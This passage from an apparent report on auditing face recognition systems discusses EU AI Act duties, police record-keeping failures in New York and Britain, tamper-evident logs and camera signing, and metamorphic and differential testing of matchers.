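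Testers who have a face recognition model's weights can compute stronger adversarial inputs and search for hidden triggers. The supplier's internal results may be even more useful per hour of work, because engineers often know which disguises or camera angles defeat their product. Training records can also show whether the model was trained on a public test set, which testers may never discover through queries.

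Suppliers can still cheat when auditors have more access. A supplier can show auditors the weights of one model and deploy another, so someone has to check that the inspected and deployed models are the same. A full inspection can also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for certain simple networks.

Suppliers object that inspection would expose trade secrets and that a leaked model would help attackers. The security objection is stronger for biometrics than for most software, since anyone with a copy of the matcher can compute attacks against it in private. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work on the supplier's premises, run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights, and accept legal liability for leaks. These safeguards add cost and still require some trust, but they mostly answer the objection, because the risk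 comes from copies leaving the building, which an inspection doesn't require.

Confidential reports are a weaker compromise. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* offers the full test report to "qualified security professionals" who sign a non-disclosure agreement. This helps a buyer who knows to ask, but she can't warn other schools, and parents can't read the report. It would be better to publish the test conditions and the results for each category, and withhold the exact objects and methods that got through. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no weakness is less reassuring when the auditor could only query the model than when they also had its weights.

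### Who must assess biometric systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act settles some of these questions for "high-risk" systems. In biometrics, this category includes remote identification, such as a watchlist search, but not systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. A bank's selfie login therefore falls outside it, although fraudsters often attack such logins.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it sets no maximum error rate. The systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't name masks or injected video, though its general wording seems to cover both. It covers insiders less clearly, since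 an administrator who swaps a face on a watchlist may be authorised to use the database.

Under Article 43, a supplier of remote identification software may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has requested and formally listed) or common specifications, which the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must assess it. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes that role. But suppliers of police systems may also assess their own products under the same conditions, so software that searches crowds could reach the police without any outside test.

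Annex VII gives an outside assessor more than query access, but in stages. The assessor can examine the training and test data, demand further evidence, and run its own tests if the supplier's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Casper and colleagues' argument suggests that access to the model should come first, because an auditor limited to queries may not find the problem that would justify the request.

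These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and delayed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay also gives the standards bodies more time. CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the main ones by late 2026. A finished standard lets suppliers assess their own systems only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN's specification for injection attacks can't serve this purpose in its present form because it isn't a full European Standard. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available by December 2027, every supplier of new remote identification software will need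 an outside assessment.

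## Keeping records from the camera to the court

Approval before sale applies to a product in general, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant is the man in a particular picture. It usually decides months after the search and depends on what the police recorded at the time. A chain of custody is the record of who held, changed or processed a piece of evidence. People can falsify it, but most of the failures that inspectors reported in New York and Britain in 2026 were simpler. Staff hadn't recorded reviews or reasons, or had kept them in systems whose records could conflict.

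### One frame from a shop camera

Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a phone. An officer collects the video, exports one frame, brightens and crops it, and submits it as the probe image for a search of arrest photographs. The software returns a list of candidates, and an examiner picks one. A detective arrests that person, and the case goes to court. An expert for the defence should be able to repeat every step from the video to the candidate list and get the same result.

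The expert first has to know that she has the same files the officer collected. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the officer wrote down the video's hash when he collected it, and the expert's copy gives the same hash, the copies are identical.

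| Step | What staff should record |
|---|---|
| Original video | File hash, camera, error of the camera's clock, who collected the file and how |
| Exported frame | Frame number, export software and settings, hash |
| Edited probe image | Every edit in order, with its settings; who made it and when; hashes before and after |
| Search | Software and model version, threshold, maximum length of the list, contents of the database at that moment, who searched and why |
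| Candidate list | Every candidate with rank and score, and every search that found nothing |
| Examiner's decision | Each reviewer's name, conclusion and reasons |
| Investigator's action | What other evidence the detective had, and when he got it |
| Court | All of the above, with the hashes of the files given to each side |

If the record of an edit says "brightness raised by 20%, then cropped to these coordinates", the expert can apply the same edits to the original frame and compare her result with the submitted probe image. If the two differ only around the mouth, someone made an edit there without recording it. A record that says "enhanced for clarity" doesn't allow this check, because nobody can repeat the edit from that description.

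Databases change, so a later search covers different people. Suppose the suspect originally ranked fourth, and the three men above him are no longer in the database. A new search will put him first, and the result will look stronger than the one the examiner saw. His similarity score should stay the same if the software scores each comparison separately and its version hasn't changed.

The expert also needs records of the searches that failed. Suppose the thief isn't in the database, and each search has a 10% chance of returning a stranger who looks convincing. If the searches were independent, an examiner who tried five versions of the picture would have a 41% chance of finding such a stranger (1 − 0.9^5). Searches using versions of one photograph are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but the expert can't estimate it from a file that contains only the successful search.

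The order of events matters after the match too. The software picked the man because he resembles the thief. If the detective then shows a witness his photograph and she identifies him, her identification is weaker confirmation than finding a stolen phone in his flat.

### Edited faces in New York

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has used face recognition since 2011. In 2019 Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology reported that NYPD examiners altered poor probe images, for example by pasting another person's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth. She wrote that such techniques "amount to the fabrication of facial identity points", according to the news story *NYPD used celebrity doppelgängers to fudge facial recognition results, researchers say*. In one case officers couldn't use the suspect's own picture, so they searched with a photograph of the actor Woody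 Harrelson, whom he was thought to resemble. They later arrested a man from the results for petty larceny, according to techyes' *Nypd facial recognition altered faces privacy*.

Software that builds a template from the whole face can't detect that the lips belong to someone else, so its similarity score is based on a composite of two people. A clean picture with a high score may look more reliable than the blurred original.

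*An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), by New York City's Department of Investigation, recommended periodic audits of the face recognition unit and written limits on edits. The Department of Investigation, which includes an inspector general for the NYPD, had been unable to audit whether the police followed their published surveillance policies because most of those policies were too general to check. The NYPD rejected the recommendations on edits and audits, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

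New York City Council then passed *Local Law 55* (2025), in force since September 2025, which obliges the NYPD to have a policy under which staff describe and date every modification to a probe image. They must keep that documentation and copies of all modified images used in searches. Biometric Update describes the law as also requiring the police to preserve the originals, but the text doesn't expressly say so. This gap is important because an expert can't check whether the description of the edits is true without the original. Other rules on evidence may require the police to keep it, but the council could easily have made this explicit. The law also doesn't require the name of the person who made the edit.

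The same law requires the NYPD to publish a yearly audit giving the numbers of requests, possible matches, rejected images and searches without a match, with separate figures for serious crimes and misdemeanours. It does not require figures on edited images or mistaken identifications, so a complete audit could omit both.

The NYPD's policy *Facial Recognition* (February 2026) allows only brightness correction, cropping and rotation. In November 2026 the inspector general reported that the software also offers other editing tools, including a paintbrush, and lets staff export a photograph to edit it elsewhere. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively but said current staff don't. An auditor could test that claim by taking a sample of recent searches, repeating the recorded edits on the original frames and comparing the results with the images that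 were searched. This is more reliable than reading the search product's log, which wouldn't show edits made in outside software.

### Missing reviews and a match from another unit

Under NYPD policy, an examiner compares the candidates with the probe image by eye, other examiners review the choice, and a supervisor approves it before a detective receives the name. The inspector general's report, released on 17 November 2026 according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, found that the NYPD had kept poor records of this process. Authorised units had failed to document peer reviews, and about 33% of the searches the Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review.

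That figure doesn't apply to the roughly 26,000 analyses that a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, carried out in 2025. It also counts searches, not matches, and some searches may have produced no candidate for a supervisor to approve. The inspector general noted that the written requirements were ambiguous. Still, a defence lawyer can learn more from a mark of "no review" than from a file with no entry for peer review, where she can't tell whether the review didn't happen or just wasn't recorded.

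The arrest of Trevis Williams shows how a poor record can mislead. In early 2025 a detective investigating a public lewdness case sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match. A few hours later the detective recorded a possible match as coming from that section. According to Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented Williams, the case management records show that the match came from a unit in the Intelligence Division. Police arrested Williams in April. He told reporters that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed.

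Anyone who read only the detective's second report would have thought the main unit had identified Williams, when it had found nobody. Two units can reach different results for good reasons, since the NYPD uses three products that search different collections of photographs. But the disagreement is still evidence, so the file should contain both results, each with the name of the product and unit that produced it. The NYPD says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's requests into a central case management system.

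Searches outside the department are even harder to reconstruct. NYPD logs contain 98 approved requests between October 2023 and October 2025 for searches of outside photographs, all sent to US Customs and Border Protection. They contain no refused requests and little explanation of the approvals, so an auditor can't tell whether every request deserved approval or nobody recorded the refusals. Biometric Update adds that the inspector general's report doesn't name the databases the border agency searched, so an outside expert couldn't repeat any of those searches.

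The inspector general also found that the NYPD had no routine process for reviewing new NIST evaluations of its algorithms. An expert can look for the relevant test if the case file names the exact version of the algorithm, but if it names only the supplier, she may quote error rates for software that the examiner never used.

### British audits of recorded searches

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) found similar gaps in British police use of retrospective face recognition, in which police search stored photographs with an image from recorded footage. Its 2026 report, which HMICFRS summarises in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, made 16 recommendations. Police request more than 300,000 of these searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*,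 but their use of the technology and their record-keeping are inconsistent.

Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on the technology, went further and said police "aren't even logging their use". That claim is too broad, since someone has counted the 300,000 requests. The group also worries, more specifically, that a person could become a suspect with no documented reason, and a count of requests doesn't resolve that concern.

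Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Auditor had no access to the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

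Only 12 of these 43 forces showed that they had met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done the audits without reporting them.

The 1% rule is also weak for small users. Some forces make fewer than 1,000 requests a year, so they would check ten files at most. If 5% of their searches had a serious fault, such as an unrecorded edit, a check of ten files would miss every faulty search about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A force with 25,000 requests would check 250 files and almost certainly find at least one. Requiring a minimum of 60 files would reduce the chance of missing them all to about 5%.

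The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined the same issue under data protection law, an approach it explains in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Its five audits covered the police forces of South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, the audits produced 107 recommendations, including comprehensive logging and internal audits, and the forces fully accepted 93. Compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches. Greater Manchester Police had no policy or defined roles for face searches of the national database.

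A later audit of London's Metropolitan Police found a pattern like the one in the Williams case. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that staff told the ICO they search the national database only when the force's own system finds no match, but that the force had not documented this process properly. The practice sensibly avoids unnecessary searches of a larger database. It also means that every match from the national database follows a failed search, and the file should record that search too.

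### What the EU requires operators to log

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for remote biometric identification. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log automatically:

- the start and end of each use,
- the reference database it searched,
- the input data that led to a match,
- the people who verified the result.

Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exemption could cover the main users of these systems.

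The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts a certain look-alike 10% of the time. Both will accept him 1% of the time if they decide independently, but 10% of the time if the second always agrees with the first. A log that contains only the reviewers' names can't show whether they decided independently, so it should also record when each decision was made and whether the second reviewer had seen the first one's answer.

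Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to include the threshold, the model version, the other candidates or the edits to the image. An expert may therefore be unable to repeat a search even if the operator logs everything the article lists. The article also doesn't require logs to include input data from searches that found nothing, so the required logs can't be used to measure how often the system missed someone. These duties also start in December 2027.

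### A log in which changes show

Even a complete log is worth little if an administrator can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes later changes visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i),

where H is the hash function and h_i the hash stored with entry i. A toy version is simple enough to check on paper. Multiply the previous hash by 37, add the top similarity score of the new search, and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 200.

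| Entry | Search | Top score | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original frame | 48 | 37 × 200 + 48 = 7,448 | 448 |
| 2 | Brightened copy | 52 | 37 × 448 + 52 = 16,628 | 628 |
| 3 | Copy with a repainted mouth | 71 | 37 × 628 + 71 = 23,307 | 307 |
| 4 | The same copy, another database | 55 | 37 × 307 + 55 = 11,414 | 414 |

Suppose an examiner wants to hide how many attempts he needed. If he deletes entry 2, entry 3 follows the hash 448, and the calculation gives 16,647. Entry 3's hash should then be 647, but the log has 307. If he keeps entry 2 and changes its score from 52 to 62, its hash should be 638, but the log has 628. Anyone who repeats the arithmetic will notice either change.

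A real log hashes the whole text of each entry, including the time and the user's name. It also needs a much stronger function than this one, which has only 1,000 possible results and is easy to cheat.

### What an intact chain leaves open

An examiner who controls the whole log can hide a deletion. After deleting entry 2, he recalculates the hashes of the two later entries as 647 and 994, and the shorter log is consistent again. If he deletes entry 4 instead, he doesn't need to recalculate anything, because the first three entries are still consistent. Only someone who knows that the last hash used to be 414 can prove that the log has changed.

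The police therefore have to send the latest hash to someone outside the police at regular intervals. A time-stamping authority can take the hash and return a signed statement that it existed at that moment, without seeing the log. If the police send a hash every evening, an administrator can still rewrite the current day's entries but not those of the day before.

He could also keep two versions of the log from the start, have both time-stamped and later produce the more convenient one. The authority wouldn't notice, because it receives only hashes and doesn't know how many logs exist. An inspector can prevent this by receiving exactly one hash per log each day and accepting no other version in court.

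None of this ensures that an entry is true. If an examiner repaints a mouth and writes "brightness corrected", the chain will preserve the false description. Searches that staff run on someone else's system may never enter the log. In one New York case, a police investigator got a fire department official to search for a demonstrator's face with the commercial service Clearview AI. A judge later found that this was clearly contrary to NYPD policy.

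Log entries can also be genuine but contain almost no information. NYPD officers made 1,710 searches in the national number-plate database of Flock Safety, a camera company with which the department had no contract. Almost 1,000 of them had a vague reason such as "investigation", or none at all, according to Infobae's *Agentes del NYPD utilizaron las cámaras Flock para rastrear vehículos* (2026). The NYPD said there was no evidence that officers had made searches for non-investigative purposes, but a log with entries like these could hardly show whether they had. Rejecting searches that lack a valid case number would help more here than cryptography.

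### Video signed in the camera

The first entry in the chain is the hardest to check. If an officer receives an altered video and hashes it, every later hash will match the altered version. Signing the video in the camera starts the protection earlier. The camera holds a private key, and anyone with the matching certificate can check that the video came from a device with that key and hasn't changed since it was signed.

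ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for network cameras, has a specification called Media Signing. The camera hashes the compressed video in short groups of frames, signs the hashes and inserts the signatures into the video stream. Replacing a frame makes the signature check fail for that part of the recording. This would reveal an injection attack on the network between the camera and the server, provided someone runs the check.

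Re-encoding a video changes its data, so the signature no longer matches even if the picture looks the same. Recorders often compress old footage again to save space, and staff may convert a video to another format or add a visible clock for the jury. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the content. Police should export the original stream without re-encoding it and make viewing copies separately.

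An exported frame is also a new file, without a valid signature from the camera. To prove where it came from, the police have to record the frame number and keep the signed video around it. They usually need to keep at least the whole group of frames that were compressed together, because compression stores most frames as differences from their neighbours.

The standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies, suits edited images better. Software that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. After an edit, it can add a new manifest that lists the changes and refers to the earlier version, so a brightened probe image could carry a record of the brightening. Software that doesn't support the standard may remove the manifest or leave one that no longer matches the image.

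If supporting software re-encodes a file and signs the result, the new signature will be valid, but it is the software's, so the expert now has to trust whoever controlled that software. She still needs the original file to check that no edits were made beyond those listed.

A valid camera signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a screen will sign whatever the screen shows. Someone who steals the signing key, or inserts images before the camera signs them, can get a valid signature for a false video. The time in the recording is only as accurate as the camera's clock. Because many installed cameras don't sign anything, a court can't treat a missing signature as suspicious.

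### Keeping evidence while deleting faces

Most of these records contain faces, and data protection law requires police to delete personal data they no longer need. British forces have failed to do this for years. The inspectors found custody photographs that should have been deleted but were still available for searches, and the ICO couldn't confirm that Metropolitan Police investigators followed the rules on keeping probe images. The Met deletes these images manually, so one can remain indefinitely if someone misses a review.

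Deleting records too early causes a different injustice, because the defence may not appoint an expert until long after Essex Police's 31-day limit on keeping live footage has passed. Unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise, the AI Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, but many trials take longer than that.

How long the police keep an image should depend on what happened to it. If a passer-by matches nobody, they can delete her face at once and keep only a count. An arrest should automatically stop the deletion of everything connected with it, including the failed searches, until the last appeal is over. The NYPD already decides how long to keep case records based on the outcome of the case. This is a reasonable model for evidence against the defendant, but the same file may contain the faces of innocent people from the candidate list.

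The police can delete an image without breaking the hash chain if the log contains only a hash of the image and the image itself is stored elsewhere. They should add a long random number to the image before hashing it and delete that number along with the image. Otherwise anyone with a copy of the image could later prove that it had been in the file. After deletion the log still shows that a search took place, but nobody can repeat the search.

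The watchlist is the hardest record to keep. Saving a full copy after every deployment would preserve thousands of faces, including those of people the police had no right to list. A better method is to store each picture once, with the dates it joined and left the list, so that an auditor can reconstruct the list for any day. When someone leaves the list, the police could move their picture to an encrypted archive that operators can't search and that opens only with a key held by a court or inspector.

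A woman whom the police listed by mistake may still have good reason to object to an archive that contains her face. If the police delete her picture, they can keep an anonymous entry with its rank and score in the disputed search. The expert can then see that another candidate scored higher than the defendant, but can no longer check whether that candidate looked more like the thief.

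## Testing without a known correct answer

An expert who repeats a search with the same files and software may get the same similarity score of 71 and still not know whether 71 is correct. Software testers call this the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a system's output for a given input is correct. A multiplication table, for example, can serve as an oracle for a calculator. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Testers therefore often rely on partial oracles, which can judge only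 some of a system's outputs.

### Unknown, unmeasurable and disputed answers

An auditor may not know whether a passer-by is on the watchlist. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher note in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (2025) that an independent review of live face recognition trials in London could confirm only 8 of 42 matches. The other 34 weren't necessarily all wrong, because a person whom nobody stopped and identified may still have been on the watchlist.

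An auditor may know that two photographs show the same woman and still not know whether the software should have given them a match strength of 71 or 78. No instrument measures the true similarity of two faces, and each product has its own scale. Likelihood ratios have the same problem.

People can agree on every fact about someone's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is suspicious. If a man stands on a platform and lets four trains go by, one guard may find this suspicious and another may not. Learning that he was waiting for a friend doesn't settle whether the software should have flagged him.

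The remedy depends on why the correct answer is unknown. The police can check a passer-by's identity, but no investigation will reveal the true value of a match strength. For suspicious behaviour, someone has to define the term before anyone can count errors in detecting it. A supplier who advertises 95% accuracy at detecting suspicious behaviour has measured how often its system agrees with whoever labelled the test videos.

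### Manipulation as an unjustified change

Without a correct output, an auditor can't define a successful manipulation as one that causes an error. She can define it as a change in the output that no relevant change in the input justifies. Let f be the system, x the original input, x′ an altered input and D a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The input includes the watchlist and the settings as well as the picture. If x and x′ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, the manipulation succeeds when

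D(f(x), f(x′)) > τ,

where τ is a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance.

In the earlier example, a suspect's rise from fourth to first on a candidate list was justified because the three men above him were no longer in the database. The same rise would have been unjustified if only the logged-in operator's name had changed, and the auditor could conclude this without knowing who committed the crime. An output can also wrongly stay the same, as when a deleted reference keeps producing alerts.

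The auditor should write down which changes count as relevant before testing, because someone can explain away almost any result afterwards. Comparing two outputs can miss manipulation that happened before the first measurement, since both outputs may be wrong in the same way. The comparison also can't distinguish an attack from a software fault, although either may harm a defendant equally.

### Planting known people in an unknown crowd

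When the auditor doesn't know who walked past, she can add volunteers whose identities she knows to the crowd, as the testers in London and Chelmsford did. As with the control records described earlier, only some of them are on the watchlist. The auditor photographs all the volunteers under the operator's rules for reference pictures and chooses half at random for the watchlist. They walk past at random times among other passers-by, while an observer who can't see the alerts notes when each volunteer enters the recognition zone. The auditor then compares those notes with the alerts.

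Swapping the two halves on the second day helps, because each volunteer should then trigger alerts only on the day his picture is on the list. An alert on the other day suggests a leftover template, a second reference or a false match.

The volunteers' results also give a rough estimate of how many wanted people the system missed in the rest of the crowd. Suppose the system recognises 40 of 50 listed volunteers, or 80%, and on the same day officers confirm 12 alerts for wanted people. The best guess is that 12 / 0.8 = 15 wanted people walked past and the system missed three of them. Uncertainty about the 80% alone makes any total from about 14 to 18 plausible. If some wanted people hide their faces, the true number of misses is higher.

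An auditor who plants volunteers knows their identities, but not what score the system should give a match. The auditor can also have actors loiter according to a script, but someone still has to decide whether the scripted behaviour is suspicious.

### Comparing independently built systems

In differential testing, the auditor gives the same inputs to two or more systems and looks for disagreements. Because the systems' score scales differ, she first sets each threshold to produce the same false match rate on the same pictures. She then runs every probe image through each system, lists the cases where their decisions differ, and checks those more rigorously, for example by finding out who the person really is.

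Comparing two products can help locate a manipulation. Suppose a defendant rises from ninth to first between two searches with product A. If product B ranks him ninth both times with the same pictures and database, the cause is probably inside product A. If he rises in both products, the auditor should examine the picture and the database. An image computed to mislead one matcher often works less well on others, so a strong match in one product and a very weak one in another is also a reason to inspect the image.

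Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) explains this for language models, which share training data and defaults. In one of its applications, a second model that the team tried only for cost reasons disagreed with the first on a single item, which exposed a wrong translation the team had already accepted.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two face recognition products each make the wrong yes-or-no decision in a fraction e of cases, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

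P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

With an error rate e of 2%, each product makes 200 errors in 10,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the products make the same mistake in only 4 cases, and disagreement reveals the other 196 errors of each. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, they make the same mistake in 102 cases, so more than half of each product's errors stay hidden.

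Real systems can share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of questions, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Those figures don't apply to face recognition, but shared components may cause shared errors there too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes evidence that systems built on the same pre-trained components tend to fail the same people.

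Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, found a similar pattern in six commercial face recognition products. When one photograph in a pair was altered to change the person's apparent sex or race, the products reported matches that people would not. The products that did best on ordinary face matching reported the most such matches. An auditor who compared only the best two would probably have found that they agreed and not investigated further.

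Before relying on a comparison, the auditor should check that the products are independent. *DiffGAN* (2024), which generates test images for comparing image-analysis networks, lists detecting reused models as a use of differential testing. If two suppliers' products make the same unusual mistakes on thousands of odd pictures, one may be a modified copy of the other, or both may contain the same licensed model.

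People can also serve as the second system. *Exploring the Lands Between* (2024) compared a matcher from the open-source library Dlib with human ratings of computer-generated faces, which have no true identity. The pairs that the software rated as much more alike than people did were mainly of children's faces. This result shows where to test next with real photographs, though it doesn't give an error rate. Human reviewers aren't fully independent of the software either, because Hancock and colleagues found that the same pairs tend to be difficult for both.

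### Rules for how the output may change

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The tester checks whether two or more outputs are related as they should be, rather than whether a single output is correct. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for x and for π − x, so a tester can find a fault without knowing either sine, and can repeat the check for millions of values without labelling any of them.

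For a face search, the auditor records the result for one probe image, makes a change and runs the search again. If the results differ by more than the tolerance, she repeats both runs to rule out random variation and then looks for the cause.

Some outputs vary from run to run even when nothing has changed, so a single comparison proves little. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in software that predicts where pedestrians will walk, using a statistical criterion to decide when a relation has failed. A camera system that drops frames under load needs a similar statistical test. The tester could play the original and the altered video 50 times each and compare how often the system raises an alert.

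A relation also has to fit the task. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of an object recognition system, which should detect the same objects whether a video runs forwards or backwards. This relation suits software that examines each frame separately, but not an alarm for abandoned luggage, because a man who leaves a bag seems to pick it up when the video plays in reverse.

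Three relations are useful for a face search. Let s(x, r) be the raw similarity score between probe image x and reference r.

The tester can delete the only picture of a person, say Anna, from the watchlist and repeat the search. Anna must no longer appear in the results. This test reveals software that still searches an old template after the record has gone from the screen. Anna can legitimately still appear if the list also holds her picture under another name, or if the operator's documents state that deletions take effect overnight. The test still passes if someone else takes her place in the results, even with a score above the threshold.

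The tester can also recompress the probe image in a way that the operator's procedures permit. The leading candidates must then keep their order, within a stated tolerance. If each score may move by at most τ, a swap between two candidates whose original scores differed by more than 2τ is a violation.

The tolerance τ has to be measured, because compression can even improve recognition. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) shrank face images to about a kilobyte and compared them with high-quality frontal photographs. At a very strict threshold, the software missed 5 of 6,968 genuine matches after compression with JPEG AI and 56 after compression with JPEG XL. It did better with JPEG AI and three other formats than with the uncompressed originals, which the study attributes to the removal of image noise. A higher score after compression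 is therefore not suspicious in itself, and each format needs its own τ. The rule can also fail legitimately if compression destroys detail in a face that was already barely large enough to process.

If the tester chooses a tolerance τ that covers 99% of harmless shifts, and the shifts are independent, a list of ten candidates will still contain at least one shift larger than τ about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). A single violation may be chance, so she should test many pictures and compare the share with violations to that 10%.

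Finally, the tester can add references of unrelated people. This must not raise the raw score of a pair that was already there:

s(x, r) after the addition ≤ s(x, r) before it.

If the software makes each comparison separately, the two scores should be equal. The ranking may change, because a newly added candidate can score higher than the existing ones. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites research showing that larger databases raise the scores of the top wrong candidates, while scores for the right person stay largely unchanged.

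The relation fails without indicating a fault when the software normalises scores, adjusting each one according to the others on the list. An auditor should ask for the raw scores. If the supplier won't provide them, she needs the normalisation formula to calculate what the new scores should be.

### Two relations worked through

These invented raw scores come from one probe image and a list of four references. The tester has set τ at 2 points for recompression, and the alert threshold is 65.

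| Reference | Original search | After recompression | After adding E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 67 |
| C | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| D | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| E | – | – | 64 |
| F | – | – | 32 |

Recompression moved C ahead of B. The system passes because no score moved by more than 2 points, and B and C were originally only 3 points apart, which is less than 2τ = 4. It would have failed if C had overtaken A, which was originally 11 points ahead of C.

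Adding E and F pushed C from third place to fourth, which is justified because E scored higher than C. But B's score rose from 62 to 67, and B now triggers an alert. Neither B nor the probe image changed, so this is a violation.

The supplier might reply that the product normalises its scores. Suppose it subtracts the list's average from each score. The original average is 60, so A gets +10 and B gets +2. Adding E and F lowers the average to 56. If B's raw score is still 62, A then gets +14 and B gets +6. Every existing reference rises by 4 points. In the table only B rises, so this kind of normalisation can't explain the change. The tester should look for a changed template or a rule that applies only to B.

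### Four products and 2,600 edited photographs

In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran a metamorphic test on face recognition products from Tencent, Baidu and Face++ and on the open-source program SeetaFace, all in versions that are now long out of date. They used image-editing software to make 13 altered versions of each of 200 photographs of different celebrities, for instance with glasses, a beard or different hair. To pass, an altered version had to score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to its original.

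On average, Tencent's product scored 99.70, Baidu's 94.75, Face++ 93.09 and SeetaFace 80.29. However, the relation applies to each pair, so a high average doesn't rule out failures. Tencent's product gave one photograph only 74 after the software made the person in it bald. SeetaFace's average was so close to 80 that many of its pairs probably failed.

Tencent's product returned no score for any version of another photograph. Zhu and colleagues excluded such cases from their averages because they resulted from undetected faces or interrupted connections. An audit of evasion should count undetected faces as successes for the attacker, as in the street tests of disguises.

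Zhu and colleagues also tested the products on 2,600 unedited photographs of about 200 people. The products' average scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the edited photographs, and the researchers concluded that edited pictures make valid tests. The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it compares only four products, each with its own scale, and a product that gives high scores to everything would rank first in both tests.

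*Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) used the faces each product found in a clean photograph as the reference, then checked whether the product still found them in a corrupted copy. This method needs no labelled faces, but it doesn't count a face missed in both versions as an error. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) tested commercial and academic detectors on images with added noise and generally found more errors for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and in dimly lit photographs.

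*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) tested software that locates people's joints. Its metamorphic tests found faults at a similar or higher rate than tests with hand-labelled pictures. Auditors could use metamorphic tests on behaviour alarms that rely on body position, where labelling every frame would be expensive.

### Systems that pass by never changing

A face search that always returns an empty list passes all three relations for face searches, because it has no hits to remove or reorder and no scores to raise. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, a program that returned 100 for every pair of pictures would have done better than Tencent's. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. A valid metamorphic relation is complete, because every correct system passes, but it is rarely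 sound, because some incorrect systems usually pass too.

The tester therefore also needs relations that require the output to change. If she adds a volunteer's reference and searches with a good new photograph of him, he should appear in the results. If she replaces the probe image with a picture of someone else, his score should fall, which it won't in the program that returns 100 for everyone. *Morphy* (2019), a testing tool, includes a check of this kind for face recognition. It tests whether a product that can tell two people apart in the original photographs can still do so after editing.

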